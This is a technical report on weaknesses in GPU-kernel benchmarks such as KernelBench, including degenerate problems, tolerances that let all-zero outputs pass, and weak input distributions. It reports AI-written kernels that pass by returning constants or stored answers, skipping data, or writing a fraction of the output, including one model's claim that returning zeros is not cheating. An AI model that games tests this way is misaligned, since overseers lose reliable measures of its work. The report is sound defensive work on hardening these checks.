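The trouble starts when the mean is much larger than the spread. Take the two numbers 10,000 and 10,001, with a mean of 10,000.5 and a variance of 0.25:

| | Exact value | FP32 value |
|---|---|---|
| E[X²] | 100,010,000.5 | 100,010,000 |
| E[X]² | 100,010,000.25 | 100,010,000 |
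| Difference | 0.25 | 0 |

At this size, neighboring FP32 numbers are 8 apart, so rounding wipes out the entire difference. This is called catastrophic cancellation. The subtraction itself is exact, but it removes the digits that the two averages share and leaves only their rounding errors. With an ε of 0.00001, the normalized value of 10,001 becomes about 158 instead of 1. Rounding can also make the computed variance negative, and its square root is then NaN. The two-pass method avoids this because it squares the deviations from the mean, −0.5 and 0.5, and gets exactly 0.25.

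Uniform inputs between 0 and 1 hide the precision that code can lose when it computes variance as E[x²] − E[x]². For these inputs, the formula gives 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the two terms are far enough apart that the subtraction loses very little precision.

Zhang and colleagues found this formula in a GPT-5.5 kernel that applies Swish (a smooth relative of ReLU), adds a bias and normalizes groups of channels. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but rose to 0.236 on tripled inputs and to 0.089 on inputs multiplied by 0.01. Both errors are serious, since normalized values typically lie within a few units of zero. The researchers attribute the first to cancellation between large squares and the second to a variance close to the rounding error.

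This explanation is probably incomplete. Multiplying every input by 3 turns 1/3 − 1/4 into 3 − 2.25, which loses the same share of its digits, and multiplying by 0.01 makes no difference either. Something that does not scale with the inputs must play a part, and it could be the bias, the curve of Swish or ε. The published listing leaves out the code that computes the sums, so readers can't tell from it which of these matters or whether the sums contain another fault. The measurements do show that the kernel is unreliable outside the range of the standard test.

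A more direct test of the formula would add a large constant to every input, which makes the mean much larger without changing the variance. None of the four hidden versions does this. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a kernel-writing system whose tests similarly give normalization kernels inputs with almost no variance.

The formula is common because it is fast. It also appears in another GPT-5.5 kernel, which Zhang and colleagues present as a real improvement in BF16. Whether it causes trouble depends on the data, so the input contract for a normalization kernel should specify how large the mean can be relative to the spread.

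### KernelBench's optional mix of distributions

KernelBench v0.1's `rand_mix` function fills a tensor from one of five distributions, which the user can specify or leave to chance:

- normal, as in `torch.randn`
- uniform between −1 and 1
- Laplace, which is symmetric around zero and produces large values more often than the normal distribution
- exponential, which is always positive
- lognormal, which is also positive and occasionally produces very large values

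The ReLU shortcut passes on two of the five input distributions but fails on the normal, uniform and Laplace inputs because they include negative numbers. If the function picks each distribution with equal probability, a single draw misses the shortcut 40% of the time, and five independent draws all miss it about 1% of the time.

Compared with the four hidden versions, `rand_mix` mixes signs within a tensor and reaches much larger numbers. In a tensor the size of the ReLU problem, the largest lognormal value would typically be in the hundreds. `rand_mix` would catch the hard sigmoid fault in the earlier table, but it would not catch the missing ε, because none of its distributions makes all the numbers tiny. A good harness could use both `rand_mix` and the hidden versions.

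The main weakness of `rand_mix` is that it is off by default, so a user has to replace the random function in each problem. Published results that don't mention this change probably come from the ordinary inputs. The change would also be visible to the AI model, because `get_inputs()` is part of the standard prompt. This helps, since a model shown that inputs can be negative should be less likely to omit code for them. KernelMutate found that varied distributions flag far more kernels than repeated draws, which suggests that the extra variety would be worth having by default.

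### Faults that need structured inputs

Scaling or negating a tensor changes all its numbers in the same way, so if they were independent and identically distributed (each drawn separately from the same distribution), they still are. The numbers within a tensor from `rand_mix` also have this property, as do the scattered outliers in *KernelBenchX*. A kernel that mixes up one part of the tensor with another can therefore pass tests on all of these inputs.

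Suppose a kernel should normalize each row separately but uses the mean and variance of the whole tensor. With 16 rows of 16 million uniform numbers, every row has almost the same mean and variance, so the output is wrong by only a few ten-thousandths. Multiplying the whole tensor by 3 or −1 doesn't expose the fault, because normalization cancels the change in scale. Multiplying one row by 10 does: the largest number in that row should become about 1.7 after normalization, but the faulty kernel returns about 6.9. The hinge-loss kernel that matched targets to rows instead of columns passed the hidden tests for a similar reason.

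Errors are especially easy to miss when the output is an average over a whole tensor. *Validation Vulnerability in MSELoss*, a bug report about KernelBench, describes kernels that pass the mean squared error problem after processing only a fraction of the data. The problem compares two tensors of about 1.07 billion numbers each. Both are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one is then multiplied by a single random scale. If that scale is close to 1, the correct answer is about 0.167. A kernel that averages only a tenth of the pairs will typically be off by 0.00002, well within the stricter tolerance of 0.0001. The report also gives the example of a kernel that reads only 4,096 pairs. It would typically be off by about 0.003, which passes at the old tolerance of 0.01 but almost always fails at 0.0001.

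The four hidden versions add little here. Reversing the signs of both tensors leaves every squared difference unchanged. Tripling both tensors multiplies the answer by nine but keeps the average just as predictable. Multiplying by 0.01 shrinks the answer to about 0.00002, so a kernel that returns zero would pass.

The bug report proposes drawing both tensors from a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5. This distribution has a finite mean, but the squares of its values have an infinite mean, so a handful of huge values dominate the mean squared error. A kernel that skips much of the data will probably miss some of these values and return a very different answer. But the billions of ordinary values contribute so little to the result that errors in processing them can go unnoticed.

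Neither uniform nor Pareto inputs reliably catch a kernel that skips only the last row. Skipping it changes the answer by about 0.000005 with uniform inputs, and the change is usually too small to detect with Pareto inputs as well. Setting the last row of one tensor to 100 and leaving the other tensor alone would add about 0.3 to the correct answer, so the missing row would be obvious. The harness can check the whole tensor over time by moving the large values to a different row in each test.

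Useful test inputs differ by operation. *AutoKernel* tests matrix multiplication on values with an extreme range of magnitudes, and softmax on rows of large identical values. *RESOLVE* chooses inputs for each operation from ten families, including sparse tensors, sums in which large terms cancel, tied values, and masks and lengths that determine which branch a kernel takes.

Some faults appear only at an exact input value. *Racer* (2026) describes one in the hardshrink operation of attorch, a library of Triton kernels. Hardshrink sets numbers close to zero to zero and keeps those beyond a threshold, 0.5 by default. PyTorch sets a number exactly at the threshold to zero, but attorch keeps it. A uniform FP32 draw produces exactly 0.5 about once in 20 million numbers, so a test with a few thousand numbers will almost certainly miss the fault. A tensor as large as KernelBench's ReLU input would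 contain dozens of exact 0.5 values. Placing −0.5 and 0.5 in a small tensor by hand requires far less computation, and the same method works for any operation whose definition contains a threshold.

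## Benchmark problems whose correct output does not depend on the input

Even well-chosen inputs can't reveal a fault if the correct output is the same for all of them. Several KernelBench problems have this defect. A kernel can pass such a problem by returning a constant, and so can a kernel that attempts the work and gets it badly wrong. These problems are degenerate, and the table shows three ways in which this can happen:

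| Correct output | Example | Inputs that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant for every finite input | mean(softmax(x)) | None |
| Constant for the inputs the harness draws | relu(x − 2), with x between 0 and 1 | Any number above 2 |
| Nearly constant | Mean of a billion independent random numbers | Numbers whose average differs from draw to draw |

The *n* numbers in a softmax row always add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. In the ReLU example, x − 2 is negative for every x the harness draws, so the output is all zeros. Standard normal inputs would produce some nonzero outputs, because about 2.3% of them are above 2. Both examples come from *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested how much AI models could speed up KernelBench problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*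 (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same two examples of KernelBench functions that don't respond to uniform random inputs.

An average does depend on the input, but only slightly. The mean of *N* independent numbers with standard deviation σ varies between draws by about σ/√N. For a billion uniform numbers between 0 and 1, that is about 0.000009, well below KernelBench's tolerances. Making a tensor 100 times larger cuts this variation by a factor of ten. KernelBench v0.1 enlarged many tensors to get cleaner timings, which also made losses and averages easier to guess.

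### Three problems that return zero

Zhang and colleagues found three problems in Level 2, KernelBench's set of short operation sequences, for which the reference returns only zeros.

Problem 80 applies a linear layer, takes the largest value in each row, subtracts the row's mean and applies GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. In Sakana AI's copy of the problem, the linear layer produces 1,024 numbers for each of 128 rows, and taking the maximum leaves one number per row. The mean of one number is the number itself, so the subtraction gives zero. GELU of zero is also zero, so the linear layer's 67 million multiplications don't affect the output.

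Problem 83 applies a 3D convolution and group normalization, then replaces every positive number with zero. It next clamps the result to the range 0 to 1, which replaces every negative number with zero, so every element is now zero. The final step, dropout, sets random elements to zero and rescales the others, which leaves the output all zeros.

Problem 23 also starts with a 3D convolution and group normalization, then averages all the values in each sample. Group normalization subtracts the mean from each group of channels, so the average of every group is zero, and so is the average of the whole sample.

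### Do the zeros depend on the weights?

Zhang and colleagues write that all three problems return zero regardless of the input or the weights. For problems 80 and 83 this is right, as long as the numbers stay finite. For problem 23 it is right only for some weights, because group normalization has a last step: it multiplies each channel *c* by a scale γ_c and adds a bias β_c. If m_c is the channel's mean before that step, the output for one sample is

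average over all channels of (γ_c·m_c + β_c)

Within each group, the values of m_c add up to zero. PyTorch initializes every scale to 1 and every bias to 0, so the output is zero. If only the biases are changed, the output is their average, which is still the same for every input.

Sakana AI's collection includes an attempted repair of problem 23 that adds 0.02 to every bias, with the code comment "make sure its nonzero". The correct output is then 0.02 instead of zero, but it still doesn't depend on the input. An AI-written kernel in the collection computes it by averaging the bias vector, without reading the input tensor.

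The output depends on the input only if the scales differ within a group. In Sakana AI's version, each group has two channels, so the channel means are *m* and −*m*. With scales of 1 and 3, the group contributes (*m* − 3*m*)/2 = −*m*, which changes with the input. Training usually makes the scales unequal, so a kernel that returns zero would give wrong results in most trained networks.

Random scales alone don't make problem 23 a good test. For the sizes in Sakana AI's version, a rough calculation with normally distributed scales and inputs gives an output that varies by only about 0.002 between samples. The channel means barely change because each one averages 12,600 positions. A kernel could therefore still pass at a tolerance of 0.01 by returning a stored answer. Adding a different constant to each sample's input would help much more, since a shift of 1 would typically move the output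 by around 0.1.

### How much the zeros raise the score

GPT-5.5 recognized all three problems and returned zeros. Zhang and colleagues measured these speedups over PyTorch with TF32 enabled:

| Problem | PyTorch's time | Speedup | Implied kernel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1.54 ms | 71× | 0.022 ms |
| 80 | 0.386 ms | 34× | 0.011 ms |
| 83 | 4.27 ms | 235× | 0.018 ms |

Without these problems, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup on Level 2 was 0.85×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Adding the speedups from these three problems, out of a hundred, would raise the mean to about 0.98×, nearly matching PyTorch, even though the kernels for them do almost no arithmetic.

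### A hinge loss with its rows and columns mixed up

KernelBench's hinge loss problem is an example of a nearly constant output. It takes a 32,768 × 32,768 tensor of predictions *p* and 32,768 targets *t*, each either −1 or 1. The reference averages

max(0, 1 − p_ij·t_j)

over all rows *i* and columns *j*. A kernel by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 used t_i instead of t_j, so it applied each target to a row instead of a column. This is the hinge loss kernel that the two AI judges flagged after it had passed the hidden tests. It ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

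The size of the error follows from the inputs. Predictions between 0 and 1 never make 1 − p·t negative, so the maximum has no effect. The two answers then differ by

(1/n)·Σ t_k·(R_k − C_k)

up to sign, where *n* is 32,768, and R_k and C_k are the means of row *k* and column *k*. Each of these means is typically within 0.0016 of 0.5, and the random signs of the targets cancel most of what remains. The final difference is typically about 0.000012. With both tolerances at 0.001, the comparison rule permits an error of about 0.002, some 160 times as much.

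Even a kernel that always returns 1 would typically be off by only 0.003. It would pass about half of all draws at a tolerance of 0.001 and nearly all at 0.01.

The four hidden versions of the inputs don't help. Negation reverses the signs of both the predictions and the targets, so every product p·t stays the same. Scaling changes the answer but keeps the rows and columns statistically alike.

To expose the fault, the rows need to differ in a way that lines up with the targets. A 2 × 2 example is enough. The predictions are 1 in the first row and 0 in the second, and the targets are 1 and −1:

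| | Correct losses | Faulty kernel's losses |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Second row | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 |

The same pattern works at full size. The harness can set half of the rows to 1 with targets of 1, and the other half to 0 with targets of −1. The answers are again 1 and 0.5, and a kernel can't pass by checking for the benchmark's dimensions. Unequal rows with random targets would be a much weaker test, because the answers would typically differ by about 0.003 and a tolerance of 0.001 would miss the fault about half the time.

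### METR's filters

METR looked for degenerate problems because a kernel can pass them by returning a saved output. It removed problems if:

- all outputs were between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding can matter more than the computation
- outputs varied too little between seeds
- outputs were too uniform along an axis of the tensor.

METR reports that its changes removed 45 of the 250 problems in Levels 1 to 3. Stanford Scaling Intelligence, which maintains KernelBench, reports 43. Neither account explains the difference.

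METR also repaired some problems instead of removing them. It varied the weights in some and randomized the variance of the inputs for certain losses and averages. It changed recurrent networks that kept state between calls so that they take the state as an input.

Randomizing the variance makes the correct average differ between draws, so a kernel that returns one stored answer fails. A kernel can still pass without reading all the data, such as one that averages only a tenth of the pairs in the mean squared error problem. The hinge loss fault would also go undetected, because a random scale would change every row in the same way. To catch these faults, the inputs need to vary within a tensor as well as between draws.

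### Which problems robust-kbench's criteria excluded

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, built on METR's filters while developing robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels with several input settings and initial weights. They first ran their own kernel-writing system on KernelBench's 200 problems in Levels 1 and 2. Its average speedup was 3.13×, but this fell to 1.49× when they excluded every problem that met any of these criteria:

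- outputs between −0.01 and 0.01
- a standard deviation below 0.01 across different weights and inputs
- outputs too uniform along an axis
- a change of less than 0.01 between input seeds
- a reference that does inefficient or redundant work, according to the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Degenerate problems do not account for the whole drop. Of the 88 excluded problems in Lange and colleagues' tables, 62 met only the last criterion. One of these is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, in which all numbers off the diagonal are zero. The reference does a full matrix multiplication, while the AI-written kernel only scales each row and runs 51 times as fast. This kernel gives the right answer for all finite inputs, and its output depends on all the data.

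In the paper's other example of an exploit, problem 13, the correct output is a true constant. An average over channels leaves one number at each position, and softmax over a single number is always 1. The fastest kernel, at 123.6×, uses 1 in place of the softmax result. Its code still contains loops for the convolution, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them.

The numerical criteria also missed problem 83, which the tables list only for its inefficient reference, although its all-zero output should have met those criteria too. Problem 23 met the criteria for variation but not the range criterion, probably because of the added 0.02. Benchmark maintainers would do better to read a suspicious problem's code than to rely on a single number.

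Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026) used the same set of problems in *KernelFoundry* to keep their results comparable, but consider some of the criteria too strict. They saw no trouble with kernels for problems that failed only the uniformity test, and an output with just two values along an axis can easily look uniform. They also argue that a comparison with an inefficient reference is still fair, and they found mistakes in the AI model's labels. Using only the criteria for range, standard deviation and effect of the input would keep 223 of the 250 problems.

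### The constant-output audit

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower defect. They ran each of the 250 references with three random seeds on each of the four input versions from their hidden tests, and flagged a problem only if its output stayed the same across the seeds in all four versions. Only problems 23, 80 and 83 met this condition.

Using four versions prevented many false alarms. With ordinary inputs alone, the audit also flagged other problems, mostly large untrained networks whose outputs differed by no more than rounding error. The outputs of all these problems varied in at least one of the other versions.

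Because the condition is strict, the audit can also miss degenerate problems. It would not flag relu(x − 2), whose output is constant on the original inputs but not on the tripled ones, yet a benchmark that tests only the original inputs would accept a kernel that returns zeros. The audit would flag relu(x − 4), because none of the four versions contains a number above 3, even though the function's output varies for inputs above 4. Constant output in all four versions is strong evidence of an algebraic identity, but the derivation has to confirm it.

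New seeds also don't change group normalization's default scales and biases, so the audit could flag problem 23 without showing that its output is zero for all weights.

A more direct check is to run the reference on one draw of the inputs and submit its output as the answer for another. If the harness accepts it, the problem can't distinguish a working kernel from one that returns a stored answer. This check uses the benchmark's own comparison rule, so it doesn't need a separate threshold such as 0.01. For the hinge loss problem, the harness would accept the stored answer at a tolerance of 0.01 but would usually reject it at 0.0001. The problem would still need structured inputs to catch Kimi's fault.

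### Repairs in KernelBench v0.1

Stanford Scaling Intelligence chose to repair problems where it could and replace only those it considered unfixable. It kept some of the large reductions and redundant operations METR had flagged, reasoning that they occur in real networks or test unusual cases.

In Level 1, the maintainers corrected losses with extra dimensions, changed some sums and averages, and removed multiplications that pushed outputs close to zero. They replaced two problems, a product over a dimension and a cosine-similarity loss. In Level 2, they changed sequences in which one operation undid another or made it pointless, such as a softmax after a global average. They also restored missing linear layers and corrected bias shapes.

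The outputs of Level 2 problems 23, 80 and 83 do not vary with the input, although according to the release notes every Level 2 problem's output should now do so. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) excluded the same three problems from a study of AI agents that repeatedly revise their own code.

### Is returning the constant cheating?

An AI-written kernel for problem 80, published as *2.80. GEMM Max-Reduce Mean-Subtraction GELU*, returns zeros and has a listed score of 4.26×. The AI model's explanation is that returning zeros is not cheating, because the operations alone determine the result. The code raises an error if a user requests the maximum along a different dimension, where this argument would no longer hold.

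This defense is sound for problem 80. Programmers want compilers to remove work that cannot affect the result, and it would be odd to forbid an AI model from doing the same. If a company had this sequence of operations in its software, the best optimization would be to replace it with zeros.

The same defense is weaker for problem 23. A kernel published as *2.23. 3D Convolution with Group Normalization Mean* returns zeros and has a listed score of 51.92×. Its comments include the condition that the bias is zero, which is the default, but omit the condition on the scales. The function that returns the zeros doesn't receive the scales or biases, so it would still return zeros if training changed them. Whether the kernel is correct depends on whether it has to work with other weights.

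In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) argues that a written contract should settle such disputes by stating which inputs a kernel must handle and what result it must give. A contract for problem 23 would have to mention the weights as well as the input tensor. If it covered only the default weights, a kernel that returned zeros would be correct.

Tam and colleagues' rules come close to such a contract. They allow algebraic simplifications that are exact for all valid inputs and weights, and forbid shortcuts that work only for particular weights or for the inputs in the test. By this standard, returning zeros is acceptable for problems 80 and 83 but not for problem 23. But another rule requires at least one custom kernel to carry out a complete operation from the reference, and a function that only fills memory with zeros would probably not qualify.

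The boundary is also unclear for problems whose output does depend on the input. In problem 14, the reference multiplies a matrix by the input and then adds up the results. Adding up the matrix's rows first gives the same answer, apart from rounding, with far less arithmetic. Tam and colleagues excluded this problem and seven others like it because the speed depends mostly on finding the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues kept all eight. The best models achieved speedups above 10× on three of them (problems 18, 42 and 44), but Zhang and colleagues point out that the kernels for these problems still have to compute something from the input.

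Zhang and colleagues' position is more convincing for measuring how well a model optimizes a given program, since noticing redundant work is part of that skill. Tam and colleagues' choice makes more sense for measuring how well a model writes the kernels themselves. In either case, a correct shortcut shouldn't get the same label as the ReLU kernel that returned its input, which gives wrong answers on ordinary negative numbers.

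### Removing or repairing the problems

A degenerate problem is not a useful test, even if the shortcut is considered valid. A kernel for problem 83 could read the wrong part of the input, skip half of the convolution and still pass, because the last steps turn any finite result into zeros. Veit proposes that every test should come with a kernel that visibly fails it, such as one that returns zeros. Problems 23, 80 and 83 do not meet this requirement with PyTorch's default weights.

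Removing such problems is the quickest remedy, and it doesn't require anyone to run the AI models again. But it makes the benchmark less varied, especially if the filters are as broad as those of Lange and colleagues. METR thought that better weights or inputs could probably repair many of the problems it had removed. Repairing a problem changes it, though, so models need to attempt it again, and the new results aren't comparable with earlier ones.

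The repair depends on why the output is constant. A wider range of inputs is enough for relu(x − 2). Hinge loss needs rows that differ, and problem 23 needs both unequal scales and inputs with different averages. No finite inputs or weights can repair problems 80 and 83, so their operations have to change. In problem 80, subtracting the mean over the batch instead of over each row would keep the differences between samples. In problem 83, clamping to the range −1 to 1 would let negative numbers through.

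## Correct outputs smaller than the error the test allows

An output can depend on every number in the input and still be too small for the harness to check. When a candidate returns zero, the relative term in KernelBench's comparison rule disappears, and the zero passes if the correct value *r* satisfies

|r| ≤ atol

A tensor of zeros passes the test whenever no correct value exceeds the absolute tolerance. Reading the reference code may not reveal this defect because, unlike problems whose output is exactly constant, these problems require a real computation. The defect depends on the combination of tensor size, input values and tolerance.

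### KernelBench's softmax problem

The current softmax problem has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each output row adds up to 1, so the average correct value is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025.

Martínez and Sorensen prove that an output of all zeros passes the test. Each row has 393,216 inputs between 0 and 1, whose exponentials lie between 1 and *e*, so the exponentials add up to at least 393,216. Each output is one exponential divided by that sum, so it can't be larger than e/393,216, or about 0.000007. In practice the largest output is about 0.000004, because the average exponential is 1.72. The absolute tolerance is 25 times that output in FP32 (0.0001) and 2,500 times that output in BF16 (0.01).

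A tolerance of 0.01 is far larger than BF16 rounding requires for an output of 0.0000025. Rounding to BF16 changes a number near 1 by up to 0.004, so the tolerance is reasonable there, but the rounding error shrinks with the number. For 0.0000025, it is at most about 0.00000001.

The gap between softmax's outputs and the tolerance widens as rows get longer. Du and colleagues calculated that the largest relative error in softmax that can pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01 is 39% for rows of 64 numbers and about 250,000% for rows of 393,216. They also tested log-softmax, which has almost the same code but returns the logarithm of each value. The average softmax output in a row of 393,216 numbers is about 0.0000025, and the logarithm of that is about −13, whose magnitude is far larger than the tolerance. Of the faults they planted, 28 in softmax passed because of the tolerance, but only nine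 in log-softmax did.

### Whether the larger tensors made it worse

Before KernelBench v0.1 enlarged its tensors, the softmax problem had 16 rows of 16,384 numbers and used normally distributed inputs, so both the size and the distribution changed. The next table separates the two, using estimates of the largest correct value in a typical draw:

| Shape | Inputs | Largest correct value | Zeros at 0.01 | Zeros at 0.0001 |
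|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16,384 (older version) | Normal | 0.0035 | pass | fail |
| 16 × 16,384 | Uniform | 0.000097 | pass | pass |
| 4,096 × 393,216 | Normal | 0.0007 | pass | fail |
| 4,096 × 393,216 (v0.1) | Uniform | 0.000004 | pass | pass |

An output of all zeros already passed at the original tolerance of 0.01, so v0.1 did not create the defect. The stricter FP32 tolerance would have rejected zeros on the old inputs, but they still pass on the new ones. The change from normal to uniform inputs mattered more than the change in size. A large normal sample contains a few numbers above 4, whose exponentials are large enough to make up a noticeable share of the row, while uniform numbers between 0 and 1 are never that large. The longer rows also made the outputs about 24 times smaller on average, which leaves more room for other errors to pass.

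### Zeros on other problems

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, checked the first 60 single-operation problems. Zeros passed on four of them in BF16 and on two in FP32:

| Problem | Largest correct value | FP32 | BF16 | Why the output is small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23, softmax | 0.000004 | pass | pass | Each row of 393,216 values adds up to 1 |
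| 37, Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | pass | pass | Divides a huge tensor by the square root of its sum of squares |
| 53, minimum | 0.0036 | fail | pass | The smallest of many numbers between 0 and 1 is close to 0 |
| 39, L2 norm | 0.0068 | fail | pass | Does the same as problem 37 for each row |

Ouyang and colleagues report their benchmark results in FP32, so only the first two problems affect those results. Agarwal and colleagues ran everything in BF16 and excluded all four problems from their success rates. METR's filter for outputs between −0.01 and 0.01 would have removed the same four.

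### Six softmax kernels that should fail

Two of the kernels that Agarwal and colleagues tested passed because of this defect. The first applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows. Each chunk added up to 1, so each row added up to 393,216/1,024 = 384. The kernel had a speedup of 1.741×, and for two days the researchers considered it their best result.

This kernel passes only at the BF16 tolerance. Its output values average 1/1,024, or about 0.001, which is roughly 384 times too large. They differ from the correct values by 0.0005 to 0.002, well below the BF16 tolerance of 0.01. In FP32, every element's error would exceed the permitted 0.0001.

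The second kernel had a speedup of 283× and wrote only 0.3% of its output. Its rows added up to 0.0026, about the sum of 1,024 correct values. This kernel would also pass in FP32 if the written values were all of similar size and the rest of the memory held numbers near zero. The researchers looked into it only because no kernel that reads and writes the whole tensor could be so fast. They would not have had that reason to investigate a speedup of 1.741×.

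Neither kernel made the library calls that the harness's cheating check looks for. The AI models also had no training reward to exploit when they wrote these kernels. The chunked kernel in particular could easily be an honest mistake about how many numbers one block of threads has to handle.

Martínez and Sorensen found three faulty softmax kernels that pass in FP32. One skips half of its output positions, and another stores every value one place too far to the right. The third lacks a barrier, an instruction that makes the threads in a block wait for one another. Without it, a thread can read a partial result before another thread has finished writing it. If this makes the sum of the exponentials too small, all the outputs in the row are too large, but the harness would reject them only if they were about 25 times too large.

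It is easy to write a sixth kernel that ignores its input and fills the output with 1/393,216. It also passes, and it is a harder test of the remedies than a tensor of zeros.

### Rescaling inputs and weights

Making the correct output larger works well for problem 53, where negating the inputs puts the minimum close to −1. Scaling the inputs doesn't enlarge the output in problems 37 and 39, because dividing a tensor by its own norm cancels any change of scale.

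Softmax responds to scaling, but only slowly. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and *a*, the largest output in a row of *N* numbers is about

a / (N·(1 − e^−a))

Tripling the inputs raises the largest output from 0.000004 to 0.000008, and the other three versions in Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests leave it at 0.000004 or less. An output of all zeros therefore passes all four. Martínez and Sorensen suggest inputs between 0 and 10 to stop zeros from passing, but at this row length the largest output would be only 0.000025. The range would have to reach about 40 before zeros failed in FP32.

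A few large numbers in each row work much better. Suppose the harness sets 16 randomly chosen numbers per row to 20 and leaves the others between 0 and 1. Those 16 positions then account for nearly all of the row's total output, and each has a correct output of about 0.06. This exceeds even the BF16 tolerance, so a kernel that returns zeros fails. The chunked kernel returns nearly 1 for most of the 16, the shifted kernel puts them in the wrong places, and the kernel that skips half of the positions will miss some of them. The harness would also detect a wrong sum in the kernel without a barrier if the error were more than about 20% in BF16 or 0.2% in FP32. All the other outputs become even smaller, though, so the harness needs to test an ordinary input as well.

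Larger inputs can also make correct kernels fail. Du and colleagues found that scaling the inputs by 300 pushed a correct kernel outside the tolerance when it summed 4,096 terms with mixed signs. The terms largely cancel, so the result stays small while the rounding errors grow with the terms. Inputs with the same sign don't have this problem, because the result and the permitted error grow too. A harness should run a known correct kernel on any new input before using that input to reject others.

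For operations with weights, increasing the weights can make the outputs larger, just as increasing the inputs can. Agarwal and colleagues learned this while building DLRM-Bench, a set of 12 kernel problems from recommender systems. In their first draft, the initial values of an embedding table (a lookup table of learned vectors) were so small that the largest output of one problem was 0.0125, or 1.25 times the BF16 tolerance. A tensor of zeros would narrowly fail that test, but a kernel that returned a fifth of each correct value would pass. After the researchers increased the initial values, the largest output was at least 38.9 times the tolerance on every problem.

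Another option is to check correctness on a smaller tensor. Triton's *Fused Softmax* tutorial tests its kernel on a 1,823 × 781 matrix using PyTorch's much stricter default tolerances. The average correct output is 0.0013, so an output of all zeros would fail by a wide margin. When Martínez and Sorensen ran two of their faulty kernels on a smaller matrix, the largest errors were 0.00077 for the skipped positions and 0.00065 for the shifted values. Both errors are too large for the FP32 tolerance but would pass at 0.01. A small test can't replace the full-sized one, because a kernel can behave differently at the benchmark's exact shape, as GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel did.

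### Measuring the error against the size of the output

Agarwal and colleagues propose two measures of error that do not change if the whole output is rescaled. The first divides the Frobenius norm of the error (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the Frobenius norm of the correct output, and must be below 0.02. The second divides the largest error by the largest correct value, and must be below 0.05. They also propose checking that the share of the output that the kernel writes matches the share of nonzero values in the reference's output, and that the output satisfies any known invariant, a property that every correct answer has. For example, each row of a softmax output must add up to 1.

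The next table shows the results of these checks on the original uniform inputs, assuming unwritten positions hold zeros. It leaves out the kernel without a barrier, whose error varies from run to run.

| Kernel | Relative Frobenius error | Share written | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Softmax in chunks | about 383 | **100%** | 384 |
| 0.3% written | about 1 | 0.3% | 0.0026 |
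| Half skipped | 0.71 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Shifted one place | 0.39 | **about 100%** | **about 1** |
| 1/393,216 everywhere | 0.28 | **100%** | **1** |

The bold entries are misses. Only the relative error catches all six. Agarwal and colleagues write that each of their checks alone detects both faulty kernels they found, but this can't be true of the check on the share written, because a row adds up to 384 only if the kernel has filled all 384 chunks.

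They also write that a kernel cannot satisfy an invariant by accident, but the shifted kernel does, because moving the values barely changes their sum. Row sums are still a useful check, since they need no reference and would expose a kernel without a barrier whenever its sum of exponentials is wrong. If the threads finish in the right order during the test, the output is correct and no check on it can reveal the missing barrier. NVIDIA's Racecheck tool, which looks for conflicting memory accesses while a kernel runs, did flag this kernel. But Martínez and Sorensen also saw Racecheck report races in NVIDIA's own matrix multiplications, so its reports don't prove a fault.

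The comparison with the reference's nonzero share matters when the correct output contains many zeros. One kernel that Agarwal and colleagues verified multiplies upper-triangular matrices and correctly writes only 50.01% of its output, because everything below the diagonal is zero.

Wrong outputs can pass either measure of relative error. If a softmax kernel skips only the last of 4,096 rows, the relative Frobenius error is 1/64, or 0.016, which passes. The second measure, the largest error, catches this kernel but can miss others when the rows' values differ greatly in magnitude. If one row contains a value near 1, this measure permits errors of 0.05 everywhere, so a kernel could output zero for all the small values in the other rows and still pass. For softmax, applying both measures to each row separately would catch these errors.

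Dividing each error by its own correct value fails where that value is close to zero. Agarwal and colleagues tried a version in which the divisor could not fall below 10⁻¹², and it made three correct convolutions look wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written kernels on neural processing units, limits both the average and the largest relative error, then applies a separate rule to failing values near zero to avoid rejecting correct kernels. Such a rule has to define "near zero" relative to the rest of the tensor, or it could exempt the entire softmax output.

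### Submitting zeros to the harness

A benchmark's maintainers can check for this defect without any AI-written kernels by submitting a tensor of zeros for each problem. They then repair or remove every problem on which the zeros pass. The check takes one comparison per problem and setting, and they need to repeat it whenever they change a shape, distribution, dtype or tolerance. Running it on v0.1 would have exposed the softmax problem before release.

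A test should at least fail an output of all zeros, but one large correct value is enough to ensure that. At a tolerance of 0.0001, all zeros fail on the older softmax problem, even though about 84% of its correct values are below the tolerance. A kernel could return zero for all of those values, compute the rest correctly, and pass. It is therefore worth recording how many correct values are below the tolerance, as well as how far the largest one is above it.

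### Why a tighter tolerance rejects correct kernels

A small enough tolerance would catch the softmax defect, but it would also reject correct kernels for other operations. The absolute tolerance would have to be below 0.0000025 to reject the shifted softmax kernel. The five correct Triton matrix multiplications that Martínez and Sorensen tested in TF32 mode needed tolerances between 0.00073 and 0.00092 to pass, about 300 times as large.

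Zhang and colleagues compared tolerances of 0.001 and 0.0001 on their seven models. The effect was largest for single operations:

| Model | Solved at 0.001 | Solved at 0.0001 | Speedup at 0.001 | Speedup at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90× | 1.25× |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32× | 0.64× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46× | 0.85× |
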